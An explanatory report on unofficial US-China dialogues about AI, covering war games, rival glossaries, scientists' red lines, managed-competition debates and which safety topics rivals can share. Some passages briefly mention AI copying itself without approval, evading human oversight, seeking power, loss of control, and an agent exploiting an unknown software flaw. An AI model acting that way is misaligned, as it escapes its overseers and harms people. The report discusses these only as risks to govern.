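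The Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest's Minderoo Foundation have paid for the meetings, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Because the funding is private, neither government can end the talks by cutting a budget, though Beijing could still stop its experts from travelling. The teams meet in third countries, and moved online during the pandemic. Recent rounds took place in Dubai and in Munich, where many security experts already gather each February.

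The participants agreed at the start to keep quiet about the talks and published nothing for several years. Meserole said that this reduced the pressure on them, and that dinners and side conversations did much to build trust. The friendships from the first meetings also helped the group keep going when it met online.

Before the early rounds, each team sent the other memos on agreed topics. Meserole found the memos about AI failures especially useful. If American officers believe that China does not understand how unreliable military AI can be, they will expect China to deploy it early and will be tempted to skip their own tests to keep up. A Chinese memo listing the same failures that worry the Americans gives them less reason to rush.

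The teams also play war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, started with short hypothetical cases and included AI and nuclear weapons in the first set. Schneider wrote each case so that either country could have caused the accident it described. When the teams later met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side and tried to stop an AI system's mistake from widening a war. The teams take turns writing the scenarios, so each learns what the other fears most.

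DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes an exercise from a separate Track 2 series in which one imaginary country's AI weapon shoots down another country's plane and kills the pilot. The first country says the algorithm made a mistake. The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe this unless the country could show how it had tested the weapon. The group then drafted standards for testing military AI and investigating accidents, including how one country could trust the other to fix a faulty weapon before using it again.

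Participants then have to tell their governments what they learned. The Americans in the May 2024 talks in Thailand met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to meet them again afterwards. A former senior official in the group described a less formal method, which was to "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues. Some delegations meet officials from both countries on the same trip. In Beijing in 2024, Americans from another long-running dialogue met the US ambassador and the head of the Chinese Communist Party's International Department, according to the Aspen Institute's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue 2024*.

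### Two glossaries

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams found early on that they lacked shared definitions for basic terms, so they set up a working group on terminology. The group held its first meeting by video, according to Tsinghua CISS. The five recognised nuclear powers had set an encouraging precedent by publishing a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, although it took them ten years of talks.

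In August 2024 the teams published parallel glossaries, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), rather than trying to write a single text. Each draws on documents from its own country's government where possible, but the Brookings glossary stresses that none of its definitions are official.

| Term | American glossary | Chinese glossary |
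|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Can select and attack targets without further human input once activated, even if an operator can override it | Divides these weapons into "unacceptable" ones, to prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, to regulate |
| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and use a tested weapon they have trained on | A person confirms critical steps, such as verifying the target and launching the strike |
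| Decision point | A time and place at which a commander expects to make a key decision | No exact equivalent; the nearest term describes how a commander reaches a decision |

China's category of "unacceptable" weapons comes from a paper it submitted to UN talks in 2022. The paper lists five features: the weapon can kill, needs no human at any stage of its mission, cannot be stopped once activated, kills indiscriminately and learns new behaviour on its own that people cannot predict. The wording implies that a weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable.

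Suppose a navy has a drone that searches an area, picks out an enemy radar and attacks it, while an operator watches and can call it back. This is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but it does not fall into China's unacceptable category because the operator can stop it. If the two governments banned "unacceptable autonomous weapons" in the Chinese sense, they would probably give up almost nothing that either army wants. An American who had read only the American glossary might think the ban went much further.

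The Chinese definition of human control, however, is stricter than the American one. The drone fails it because nobody confirms the target before the strike, but it might pass the American test if the operator knew enough about the area when launching it. The Chinese team notes that "meaningful human control" is a scholars' phrase and not an official military term in China, so the Chinese military may not accept this definition. The difference still matters for the understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, because the two governments could promise to keep humans involved in military decisions and mean different things.

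Both teams have since added terms for AI risks. At their 12th round, in February 2025, they exchanged 20 such terms and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks(Part I)* (2025). Some of the American definitions are surprising, such as that of "existential risk", which covers any event that would permanently harm a fifth of the world's people. The term usually refers to human extinction or something close to it.

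### Scientists, business people and a Party department

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists rather than security experts. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University started them in October 2023. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* lists five meetings, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Scientists from other countries also take part, so the dialogues are not strictly US-China talks.

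IDAIS participants work towards a public statement, which they sign by name. At the Beijing meeting in 2024 they proposed red lines, including a ban on AI systems copying or improving themselves without human approval. In Shanghai in July 2025 they called again for red lines, and for research on systems that are safe by design, according to *Special Edition*, an issue of the newsletter aisafetychina. In their statement from the London meeting, held at the Royal Society in April 2026, they warned that within a year non-state actors with little technical skill could acquire some of the cyberattack methods that only states now have, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

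Public statements signed by famous people attract attention that a private war game cannot. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* called the 2024 Venice statement the group's most substantive consensus so far, though the Berggruen Institute publishes Noema and hosted the meeting. But a public statement must be acceptable to everyone who signs it, whereas the Brookings and Tsinghua glossaries could leave disagreements visible.

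The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit in New York, and the China-U.S. Green Fund run a dialogue on the digital economy that is dominated by trade and industry. Its eighth round met in Beijing in October 2025, with 16 Chinese and 8 American delegates. Dennis Blair, a former US director of national intelligence, led the Americans, who included an insurance executive and a technology lobbyist. The Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of the country's semiconductor industry association. The delegates met off the record but then published a joint text, the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Drafting continued after the meeting, since the text mentions a later deal on TikTok.

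The text makes 20 recommendations to the two governments. These include agreeing not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres, starting talks on safety tests whose results both could use, and setting up a separate dialogue between leading AI laboratories and safety experts on loss of control. Others read like a bargain, in which China would get easier access to less sensitive chips and more visas for its scholars, while both countries would respect intellectual property and avoid building excess capacity. The delegates also ran into a translation problem, because the Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese reader may therefore understand an American proposal for talks on "AI security" as something much broader.

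The Asia Society in New York and the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party began a Track 1.5 dialogue by video in October 2023. About 40 people attended the third round in Beijing on August 25, 2026. They called for more cooperation in six areas, including AI, food security and health care, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026). The reports of the meeting mention no joint document and give little detail on AI. Christopher Nixon Cox, a grandson of President Nixon, said the two countries could agree on preventing AI from harming children, according to China Daily's *Dialogue seeks tangible results in Sino-US ties* (2026).

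The main advantage of the China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue is access to senior Party officials. Liu Haixing, who heads the Party's International Department, gave the keynote speech at the third dialogue. The day before, the Americans met Wang Huning, a member of the Party's highest body, according to Xinhua's *Wang Huning meets US delegates attending third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue* (2026). But Chinese state media named no serving American official among the participants, so the half-official status implied by "Track 1.5" applied mainly to the Chinese side. The Americans could relay a message from Wang, but they could not speak for their government.

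### Whether the experts shaped the nuclear statement

Participants often cite Biden and Xi's statement in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven months earlier, in April, Brookings had publicly reported that its team and the Tsinghua team shared this view.

The remaining evidence is what participants say. At the January 2025 webinar, Kahl said that the group was proud to see the presidents endorse the principle, but did not claim that the group had caused the endorsement. Forrest, who helps to fund the dialogue, went further, saying that the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". This is unlikely, because the American glossary appeared less than three months before the Lima meeting and has no entry on the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

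The idea could also have reached Lima through the US government. The Pentagon had already made the same commitment for American forces in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, released when Kahl was in charge of Pentagon policy. In May 2024, a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. On the American side, the principle may therefore have passed from the government into the dialogue.

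China's agreement is harder to explain, and the dialogue may have contributed to it. Chinese experts could have told officials that the Americans meant what they said and that China would give up little by making the promise. But neither government mentioned the experts in its account of the Lima meeting. The influence of the official talks in Geneva, which aisafetychina credits instead, is no better documented.

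An earlier claim has the same weakness. An anonymous participant in the Thai talks told DefenseScoop that without Track 2, AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in 2023, because officials first had to become comfortable with the subject. This is plausible, but ChatGPT had come out a year earlier, and by the time of the summit leaders around the world were talking about AI.

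Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Xiao wrote an essay calling for better communication about major AI incidents and joint discussion of safety testing (in Xiao, Sun and colleagues, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, CISS collection, 2026). By November, Bessent was promising both. The essay may not have been the source of either promise, since Bessent presented the incident channel as an American idea, and American officials had suggested comparing safety methods in 2024.

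The digital economy dialogue shows why such matches prove little. A few of its 20 recommendations were likely to match later policy by chance. The governments agreed to hold AI talks in 2026, as the delegates had advised. But the delegates had also asked them to restore academic exchanges, and nine months later the Pentagon put Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong on its list.

The influence of official talks on unofficial ones is easier to document. At their 13th round, in Dubai in November 2025, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams based their discussion of AI and nuclear weapons on what the presidents had agreed in Lima, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The official statement gave the experts a subject both governments had approved.

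Some outside evidence suggests that these dialogues have had influence within China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in international discussions of AI safety, to a small group of scientists who began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s. The scientists joined international forums and statements on AI risk while building support at home. These forums included the official Bletchley summit, so Track 2 dialogues can explain only part of the effect.

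### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that the Chinese participants are independent. One member of the CISS team came from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which Western analysts have long linked to China's Ministry of State Security. The Chinese partner in the Aspen dialogue is the Communist Party's training school, and that dialogue began in 2013 with Xi's "explicit endorsement", according to the Aspen Institute's *The U.S.-China Track II Dialogue*. When several Chinese experts express the same view, they may be repeating one official position.

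Participants can reply that these connections make the talks useful, because a professor with no access to officials could speak freely but nobody in the Chinese leadership would hear what the Americans had said. The Chinese experts also sometimes disagree with each other, at least on fairly safe subjects. At the webinar, Lu Chuanying doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks, and Xiao said that Chinese scientists were arguing fiercely about this. On military policy, Schneider said that the United States had published its rules for using AI while the dialogue was still waiting for China to do the same. The Chinese experts cannot provide those rules because they do not speak for the army.

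The same people also appear repeatedly in these dialogues. Xiao helps run the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue and was a delegate to the digital economy dialogue. The Brookings centre that Ryan Hass directs is named after John Thornton, who co-chairs the Asia Society's board and attended its last two Beijing rounds. Yao signed each of the first three IDAIS statements, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

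People who meet repeatedly can take part in exercises that strangers probably would not, such as a war game about nuclear escalation. But trust may develop only among a few dozen participants, and not among the generals and company executives who make the decisions. CISS tries to involve more people by drawing on a pool of nearly 30 Chinese experts, who also meet among themselves. The digital economy delegates want AI companies and telecoms operators to join future talks.

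The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumed that someone at every such meeting was collecting information on the Americans. "We actually want to impart information," the official said, adding that a report through Chinese intelligence would deliver it faster. This works for messages the Americans have planned to send. A war game is riskier because it shows how people who recently ran American defence policy react under pressure. Imaginary countries and cases help keep secrets out of the discussion, but they don't hide how the players think. The Chinese side runs the same risk when it sends retired colonels.

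Some American officials doubt that private citizens can achieve anything in such talks, Hass said on the Brookings podcast. David Edelman, a former official who takes part in the dialogue, answered that governments can have "total deniability". Officials can take the parts they like from an idea that goes well, and both governments can say they had nothing to do with one that goes badly. Edelman added that officials need others to do this work because they have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies. Edelman said that Track 2 can supply better ideas than official talks, but did not claim that it has better access.

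Deniability also makes the dialogues' results harder to measure. A government that wants to be able to disown a conversation will rarely admit to learning from it, and participants can claim credit without much fear of contradiction. The dialogues' stated goals are also hard to verify. Xiao believes the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has achieved its original aim of building understanding and trust among the experts, but outsiders cannot check this.

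The experts' work on definitions will be easier to judge. At their 14th round, in Munich in February 2026, they tried to clarify what each side means by "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026). The American glossary already defines the term as a situation in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. The two governments still have to decide which incidents belong on their new channel. If they publish a definition, anyone will be able to compare it with the experts' versions.

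## Research groups on managing strategic competition

Research groups commission and publish studies, often by American and Chinese scholars working on the same question, and argue in print about how far the two countries should compete. Experts in Track 2 dialogues, by contrast, usually talk in private and then brief officials.

Pairing US and Chinese scholars shows where the two countries disagree. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP), a New York think tank, collected short papers from a US-China working group. In the NCAFP collection (2026), Su Liuqiang of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies wrote that Trump wanted to sell beef, Boeing aircraft and beans, while Beijing wanted to talk about trade, technology and Taiwan.

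### Georgetown's research group and *Cold Rivals*

Georgetown University in Washington founded its Initiative for U.S.-China Dialogue on Global Issues in 2016. Its managing director, Dennis Wilder, had worked on China at the White House and the CIA. In 2017 Wilder led workshops for American and Chinese scholars on "strategic trust" and on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. The scholars looked for common interests that the two countries could expand, according to Georgetown's *Peace and Security*. In 2019 the initiative had a new research group, "Managing Strategic Competition", which Wilder ran with Evan Medeiros, who had been Barack Obama's senior White House adviser on Asia, and Wang Jisi of Peking University, one of China's leading specialists on the United States.

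The group met in Washington on April 4, 2019. Seven of the 16 people on the programme came from Chinese institutions, and most sessions had speakers from both countries. Wang and the American historian Hal Brands discussed earlier rivalries between great powers, and another panel looked ahead to 2035. According to Georgetown University's *Research Workshop on Managing Competition and the Future of U.S.-China Relations* (2019), participants widely agreed that competition had become more prominent than in the previous 40 years. They also concluded that the Cold War was a poor model, because the United States and the Soviet Union had never had economic and cultural ties as close as those between the United States and China. That evening the scholars had dinner with State Department officials, and the next day three Chinese specialists on the United States spoke in public.

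The participants decided to turn their papers into a book, which took four years. *Cold Rivals*, edited by Medeiros, came out in 2023. Only three of its 14 contributors were Chinese scholars, so it was less balanced than the workshop. According to a review in the *New York Journal of Books*, its American and Chinese authors largely agree that strategic competition now dominates relations and will last. In *Book Review*, Jeffrey Reeves (2024) found that it added little to similar books, but praised two chapters on economics and technology.

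The main disagreement is over what caused the rivalry. Medeiros points to both structural factors and particular events (*CLM Insights Interview with Evan Medeiros*, China Leadership Monitor, 2024). Wang puts more weight on Washington's role. Wang's chapter is subtitled "China's Reaction to U.S. Strategic Pressure 1979-2022", according to the contents list on the bookseller Schweitzer Online's site.

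The cause of the rivalry matters for policy as well as history. If the rivalry comes from two large powers pressing against each other, both governments have to restrain themselves. If it comes from American pressure, Washington could end most of it alone, and Chinese officials have little reason to offer anything in return.

### The Cowhey working group

The Working Group on Science and Technology in U.S.-China Relations, chaired by Peter Cowhey, a dean at the University of California San Diego, worked only on American policy. Its 28 members were China specialists, scientists, business people and former officials at American institutions, among them Medeiros and the patent lawyer Mark Cohen. They met in person three times, starting in September 2019, and then online. The Carnegie Corporation of New York funded the work. They wrote their report, the 21st Century China Center's *Meeting the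 China Challenge* (2020), for the next president's transition team and published it two weeks after the election.

The report makes 16 general recommendations for strengthening American innovation, reducing specific security risks, and keeping as much openness as possible. The members thought politicians had exaggerated China's lead. They blamed America's weaknesses on its own mistakes, above all low research spending.

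For basic research, the group recommended a "small yard, high fence" approach, in which the government would classify a few fields and move that work from universities to secure laboratories, while leaving the rest open to foreign scientists. The group suggested starting with three tests: the technology is essential to the military, few people know how to make it, and the United States is truly ahead in it. University research to improve a common image recognition method, for example, would stay open. An army could use the method, but thousands of people already understand it, so it fails the second test. Universities would also have to enforce strict rules on disclosing foreign money.

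The group opposed broad limits on sharing AI research because they would slow American laboratories, which build on each other's published work, and drive researchers who can move to countries such as Canada and Britain. It also rejected the popular idea that China's large population gives it a decisive advantage in data. Shopping records help predict purchases but do not help a computer find missiles in satellite images, and beyond a certain point more data of the same kind adds little.

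The group wanted the United States to admit more foreign AI specialists while screening out the few who posed a high risk. It saw most Chinese students as a gain for the United States and a loss to China, since so many stay after their doctorates. Denis Simon has since made a related argument for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint. According to Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, he sees the contest for talent as one between whole systems rather than a race to win individual scientists.

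### What became policy

The government adopted the group's advice on factories more readily than its advice on people.

| Advice in 2020 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Raise federal research spending to at least 1% of GDP | It stayed well below 1%, although company spending kept total R&D above 3% |
| Subsidise advanced chip factories | Congress did so in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 |
| Restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China, but keep selling finished chips for civilian use | From October 2022 Washington restricted both equipment and the most advanced AI chips |
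| Expand AI testing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology | The Biden administration set up an AI safety institute there in 2023 |
| Lift limits on work visas and green cards for AI specialists | Congress left the limits in place, and in 2025 Trump put a $100,000 fee on many new skilled-worker visas |
| Fence off a few fields and leave the rest open | The Biden administration adopted the slogan, but the Pentagon now lists whole universities, including Fudan |

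Some policy matched the group's advice, but no public evidence shows that the report changed a decision. Senators had introduced a bill to subsidise chip factories in June 2020, five months before the report came out. Jason Matheny, a member of the group, could have carried its ideas into the White House when he took a senior post there on technology and national security in 2021.

### RAND's withdrawn study

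*Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain, 2025) examines how to make the rivalry less dangerous. RAND, a think tank that does much of its work for the US government, published the study in October 2025 with funding from a private donor, Peter Richards. It draws on paired papers by American and Chinese scholars about Taiwan, the South China Sea, and science and technology. Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain did not expect the rivalry to end and looked for a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement that lets rivals coexist without settling their quarrel.

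They set demanding conditions for one. Each government would have to accept that it cannot destroy the other and that the other is politically legitimate. The two governments would also need shared rules on particular disputes, some common principles for world politics, ways to recover from a crisis, and restraint in building weapons that threaten the other's survival. The study's first recommendation was therefore that Washington reject "absolute versions of victory" and accept the legitimacy of the Chinese Communist Party.

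Michael Mazarr and Gregory Fauerbach wrote the American paper on technology, and Lu Chuanying, who also took part in the Brookings-Tsinghua webinar, wrote the Chinese one. Mazarr and Fauerbach criticised their own government for never saying what would count as success. American officials want to stay ahead in AI but rarely say by how much or for how long, so any Chinese advance can justify another restriction.

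The study recommended that:

- Washington say publicly that it does not want to hold back China's general economic development;
- each government warn that interference with its laboratories, data centres or chip plants would bring an immediate and proportional response;
- both promise restraint in some uses of technology, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks in peacetime and experiments that make viruses more dangerous;
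- both expand basic research under the STA in fields that raise few security concerns.

Mazarr and colleagues listed joint work on AI escaping human control among the "bolder" ideas that would have to wait for better relations. That was too cautious, because the two governments agreed less than a year later to set up an AI incident channel. But the detailed joint study of possible accidents that RAND proposed has not publicly begun.

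RAND promoted its study *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025) in an October 16 newsletter, *How to Stabilize the U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025), and then withdrew it. The Wire's *The many blunders of Trump's China policy* reported that the withdrawal came within a couple of days. On the study's web page, RAND says only that it withdrew the document "for further review". Its general notice, *Publication Withdrawn*, explains that RAND withdraws publications "in exceedingly rare cases", to uphold its research standards or for other reasons. The study's page still showed it as withdrawn in July 2026, and there is no public sign that RAND has reissued it since.

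Copies are still online, but readers should not treat them as research that RAND stands behind. The silence has led to unsubstantiated guesses about political pressure. Some commentators had made too much of the study before it disappeared. The Japan Times' *Stability and US-China competition* (2025) rejected claims that it marked an important shift in American thinking. Earlier RAND work supports this view, since Heath and Thompson's *Avoiding U.S.-China Competition Is Futile* (2018) had already argued that the two countries could not end their rivalry and should manage it.

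### A proposal from Fudan University

Zhao Minghao, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, and Chen Yutong, a graduate student there, gave similar advice in the *China Quarterly of International Strategic Studies* in July 2026. According to a summary in the South China Morning Post, they argued that scientific ties can steady the whole US-China relationship if the two governments stay in constant contact, set a clear boundary between security and development, and accept fewer areas of joint work.

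This is close to the Cowhey group's small yard. The difficulty is deciding who draws the boundary. The Cowhey group expected the US government to draw it with advice from American scientists, whereas Zhao and Chen Yutong want both governments to keep discussing it. Zhao would treat AI in the same way. *China and the United States Should Manage AI Competition* (Zhao, 2026) calls for gradual, "modular" dialogue, so that the two sides can make progress on one subject while they remain stuck on another.

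### Whether either country can win

These proposals share an argument, often called managed competition, which starts from the claim that neither country can defeat the other without losing more than it would gain. Both have nuclear weapons, and their R&D budgets are about the same size. Heath and Thompson add that the rivalry has structural causes, so friendly gestures will not end it and needless aggression will make it worse.

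Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House select committee on China, and Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, disagree in their 2024 *Foreign Affairs* essay "No Substitute for Victory". Mazarr and colleagues describe this camp as wanting to weaken the Communist Party's legitimacy and keep up as much pressure as possible. The camp sees the détente of the 1970s, when Washington tried to ease tensions with Moscow, as a mistake that the United States should not repeat with China.

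Someone who hopes for victory over China could still support limits in the meantime. The Soviet collapse shows that victory over a nuclear power is possible, but the Cold War lasted more than 40 years, and American presidents signed arms agreements with Moscow during it. The Soviet economy was also much weaker than China's is now. The sharper disagreement is over whether Washington should openly seek the Chinese Communist Party's downfall. Doing so would give Chinese leaders a strong reason to treat every American proposal as a trap.

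Some Chinese scholars object that China is not trying to win. Chinese officials long resisted calling the relationship a "competition", and Lu considers the word too mild for American policy, which he calls containment. Lu says China wanted to join global research networks and turned to self-reliance only after Washington punished companies such as Huawei.

Other specialists read the Chinese record differently. In *The Long Game*, Rush Doshi uses Party documents to argue that Beijing has a long-term strategy to displace American leadership. Mazarr and colleagues reply that such writers sometimes rely on too few sources and take them out of context, though Mazarr's group also thinks that Beijing wants predominance in many technologies. China's spending cannot show whether it seeks self-reliance or supremacy, because a country pursuing either goal would build many of the same laboratories and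 chip plants.

Chinese scholars are less divided over the word "competition" than this dispute suggests. Wang and Fudan's Wu Xinbo both used it in the titles of their chapters in *Cold Rivals*, and Xi told Trump in September 2026 that the two countries could compete in AI.

### Whether an uncontrolled rivalry is dangerous

Managed competition also rests on the claim that a rivalry without limits could lead to a war that neither side wants. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a private crisis simulation that Michael Swaine helped run with American and Chinese players. The American team thought it was showing restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. One game cannot show how often this would happen in real life, but it suggests that a rival may misread even a reassuring signal. Governments trying to manage competition would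 therefore need to explain their actions as well as moderate them.

Gallagher thinks weakness is the greater danger. Mazarr and colleagues quote his warning that constant efforts at dialogue create a "permissive environment" that "invites war". This would be a strong objection to dialogue without military strength, but the RAND study combines the two. It recommends that Washington convince Beijing that a war over Taiwan would do China serious harm, while reassuring it that the United States does not seek the island's permanent separation. Doshi finds China's aims alarming but also supports reassurance on specific issues.

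Lu agrees that the technology rivalry could escalate through misunderstanding, but blames American pressure for much of the danger. On this view, crisis rules alone would not address the underlying cause, and Chinese officials say much the same about military hotlines. But a government can blame its rival for a danger and still want protection from it, as Moscow and Washington both did after the Cuban missile crisis.

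### Whether limits need trust

The last claim is that rivals can agree on limits without trusting each other. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment makes this case for AI in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (2026). He places himself between Americans who want sweeping treaties and sceptics who think China will cooperate only when it is desperate. An AI model that helps terrorists is dangerous whether it comes from San Francisco or Hangzhou, so each government has its own reason to act.

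People who want victory answer that China will sign limits and then break them. They can cite the 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The Cowhey group's report, which misdates the agreement to 2013, states that Chinese hackers resumed after a brief pause. Mazarr and colleagues take the same episode as evidence that Beijing will accept limited, temporary restraint. Both readings fit the facts. A pause is worth having if the United States gives up little for it and nothing permanent.

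Limits without trust work best when each side can detect violations. Promises of restraint in cyberspace are weaker than promises about missiles because American satellites cannot count AI-assisted hacking tools as they could Soviet missile silos, and victims of cyberattacks often struggle to prove who attacked them. The RAND study's conditions also go well beyond limits without trust, because a government that accepts its rival's legitimacy and shares its principles for world politics already trusts it to some degree. Singer's narrower proposal does not require that trust.

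Beijing may also see little need to hurry. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) argues that China is concentrating on its long-term strength rather than on breakthroughs with Trump. A country that expects to be stronger in ten years has reason to refuse lasting limits but accept temporary ones that give it time to build that strength.

Lu objects that the limits would preserve the US lead. Even the small yard, which the Cowhey group designed to keep most research open, looks to Lu like an attempt to stop China catching up. Mazarr and colleagues found that Americans and Chinese meant different things by a stable status quo. For the Americans, it included continued US leadership in science and technology, which the Chinese saw as a way of holding their country back. Two governments that distrust each other can agree to leave each other's data centres alone, because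 both have data centres to lose, but they will find it much harder to agree on a limit that keeps one of them behind the other.

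## AI safety work that rivals can share

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* reports that both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war and that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. AI safety methods are often harder to separate from the technology they protect.

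### Safety methods that also improve models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example of a safety method with other uses. People rate a model's answers, and training steers the model towards answers that earn better ratings. Developers use the method to stop a model from giving dangerous advice, but it also makes the model more useful for almost any task, including military ones.

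RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds two more examples. A developer could use a test of a model's hacking ability to train the model to hack. Interpretability research, which studies a model's inner workings to check its safety, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs. Such designs help developers who are short of advanced chips, as many in China are.

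A government may also take more risks with AI that it considers safe. American officials worried that Pakistan would keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness if it had the locks. Chinese officials reportedly object to military hotlines for much the same reason.

One reply is that China's researchers will discover most of these methods anyway. RAND answers that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress speeds up. This argument is weaker now than in January 2025 because the American lead has shrunk, which leaves less knowledge that could leak. By October 2026 the best Chinese models were about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that China Daily reported. However, public scores do not measure what laboratories have yet to release.

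### Two kinds of leak

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes two risks of talking to a rival. "Proliferation" means spreading knowledge of how to build AI with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" means revealing how capable a country's AI is when its government wants to keep this secret. An engineer causes proliferation by explaining a new training technique, but can disclose a capability just by mentioning that an unreleased model can find flaws in banking software.

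Safety work can also hint at a country's AI capabilities, a risk that is easy to overlook. If American delegates keep returning to AI-designed pathogens, their Chinese counterparts may conclude that an American laboratory has a model that is good at biology. They may draw a similar conclusion if a company suddenly tightens its safety measures. Either guess could be wrong, and a government that overestimates its rival may speed up its own AI development.

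Guest and Williams sort topics for unofficial talks mainly by whether people can discuss them usefully without private information.

| Theme | Lower risk of a leak | Higher risk of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for companies and governments | Lessons from audits and regulation | Dangerous abilities seen in unreleased models |
| Keeping dangerous AI from third countries | Norms for publishing research | Details of how companies secure their models |
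| Technical safety methods | Detecting abnormal behaviour; keeping AI systems safe when they interact; discouraging them from seeking power | Better ways to train models on human feedback |
| Testing | Whether a model could evade human oversight | Whether a model could help with an attack |

Guest and Williams describe what might leak, but they do not weigh the harm from a leak against the accidents that a conversation might prevent. Their brief also covers only the topics on the agenda, so it leaves out spying on delegates.

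Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and 20 co-authors consider joint technical work as well as talks. They note that a partner might learn secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid, or sabotage joint projects. Of the four areas they examine, they judge shared protocols and research on verification less risky than shared infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, and verification mostly confirms claims that somebody has already made, whereas a shared computing cluster could also be used to train a weapon system.

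*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares cooperation between rivals on AI safety to Boeing and Airbus working together on aviation safety. Its areas of mutual interest include certain risk evaluations, as well as verification and risk-management standards. This is compatible with Bucknall's ranking, because some evaluations are much safer to share than others.

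### Where American and Chinese documents agree

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, technical standards, company white papers and reports on new models. Bilingual researchers collected the documents in April 2024 and labelled 430 passages by the risk or type of governance each discussed. Two of them then separately graded how far the countries agreed on each subject, and settled differences between their grades by discussion.

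| Agreement | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users knowing too little about a system; unreliable performance | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions that are hard to explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; deliberate attempts to make models misbehave |
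| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data and computing power; liability; trial schemes |

Agreement is strongest on broad aims that require little of a government. Agreement on dangerous capabilities is weaker than it looks. A Chinese state-linked institute tests whether models give out information on hazardous chemicals, but classes this as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. The question in American documents is how much a model would help someone build a weapon beyond what they could find online. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents would pass a content test, but it might still help a chemist with a series of harmless-sounding steps towards making one.

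The American half of the comparison is dated. Of its 189 passages, 161 come from executive-branch documents, and many of those are from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that common ground does not show where talks would do the most good.

Newer policies suggest that the two governments' concerns have moved closer since then. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump issued an order and a memorandum on AI security that cover tests of frontier models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites new guidance from a Chinese technical committee that publicly assesses the weaknesses of Chinese models.

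### A common form for incident reports

A common form for reporting AI accidents would let each country compare its own accidents with those abroad. Existing public databases rely on news reports, so they miss accidents that companies don't disclose. RAND notes that the United States could also learn from China's experience, because all three Chinese AI regulations in force in early 2025 required some kind of incident reporting.

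The blank form reveals almost nothing, but a completed one might reveal sensitive information. For example, if an AI agent has exploited an unknown flaw in widely used software, a description of how the exploit works would help an attacker, so the developer should leave it out until the software's maker has fixed the flaw.
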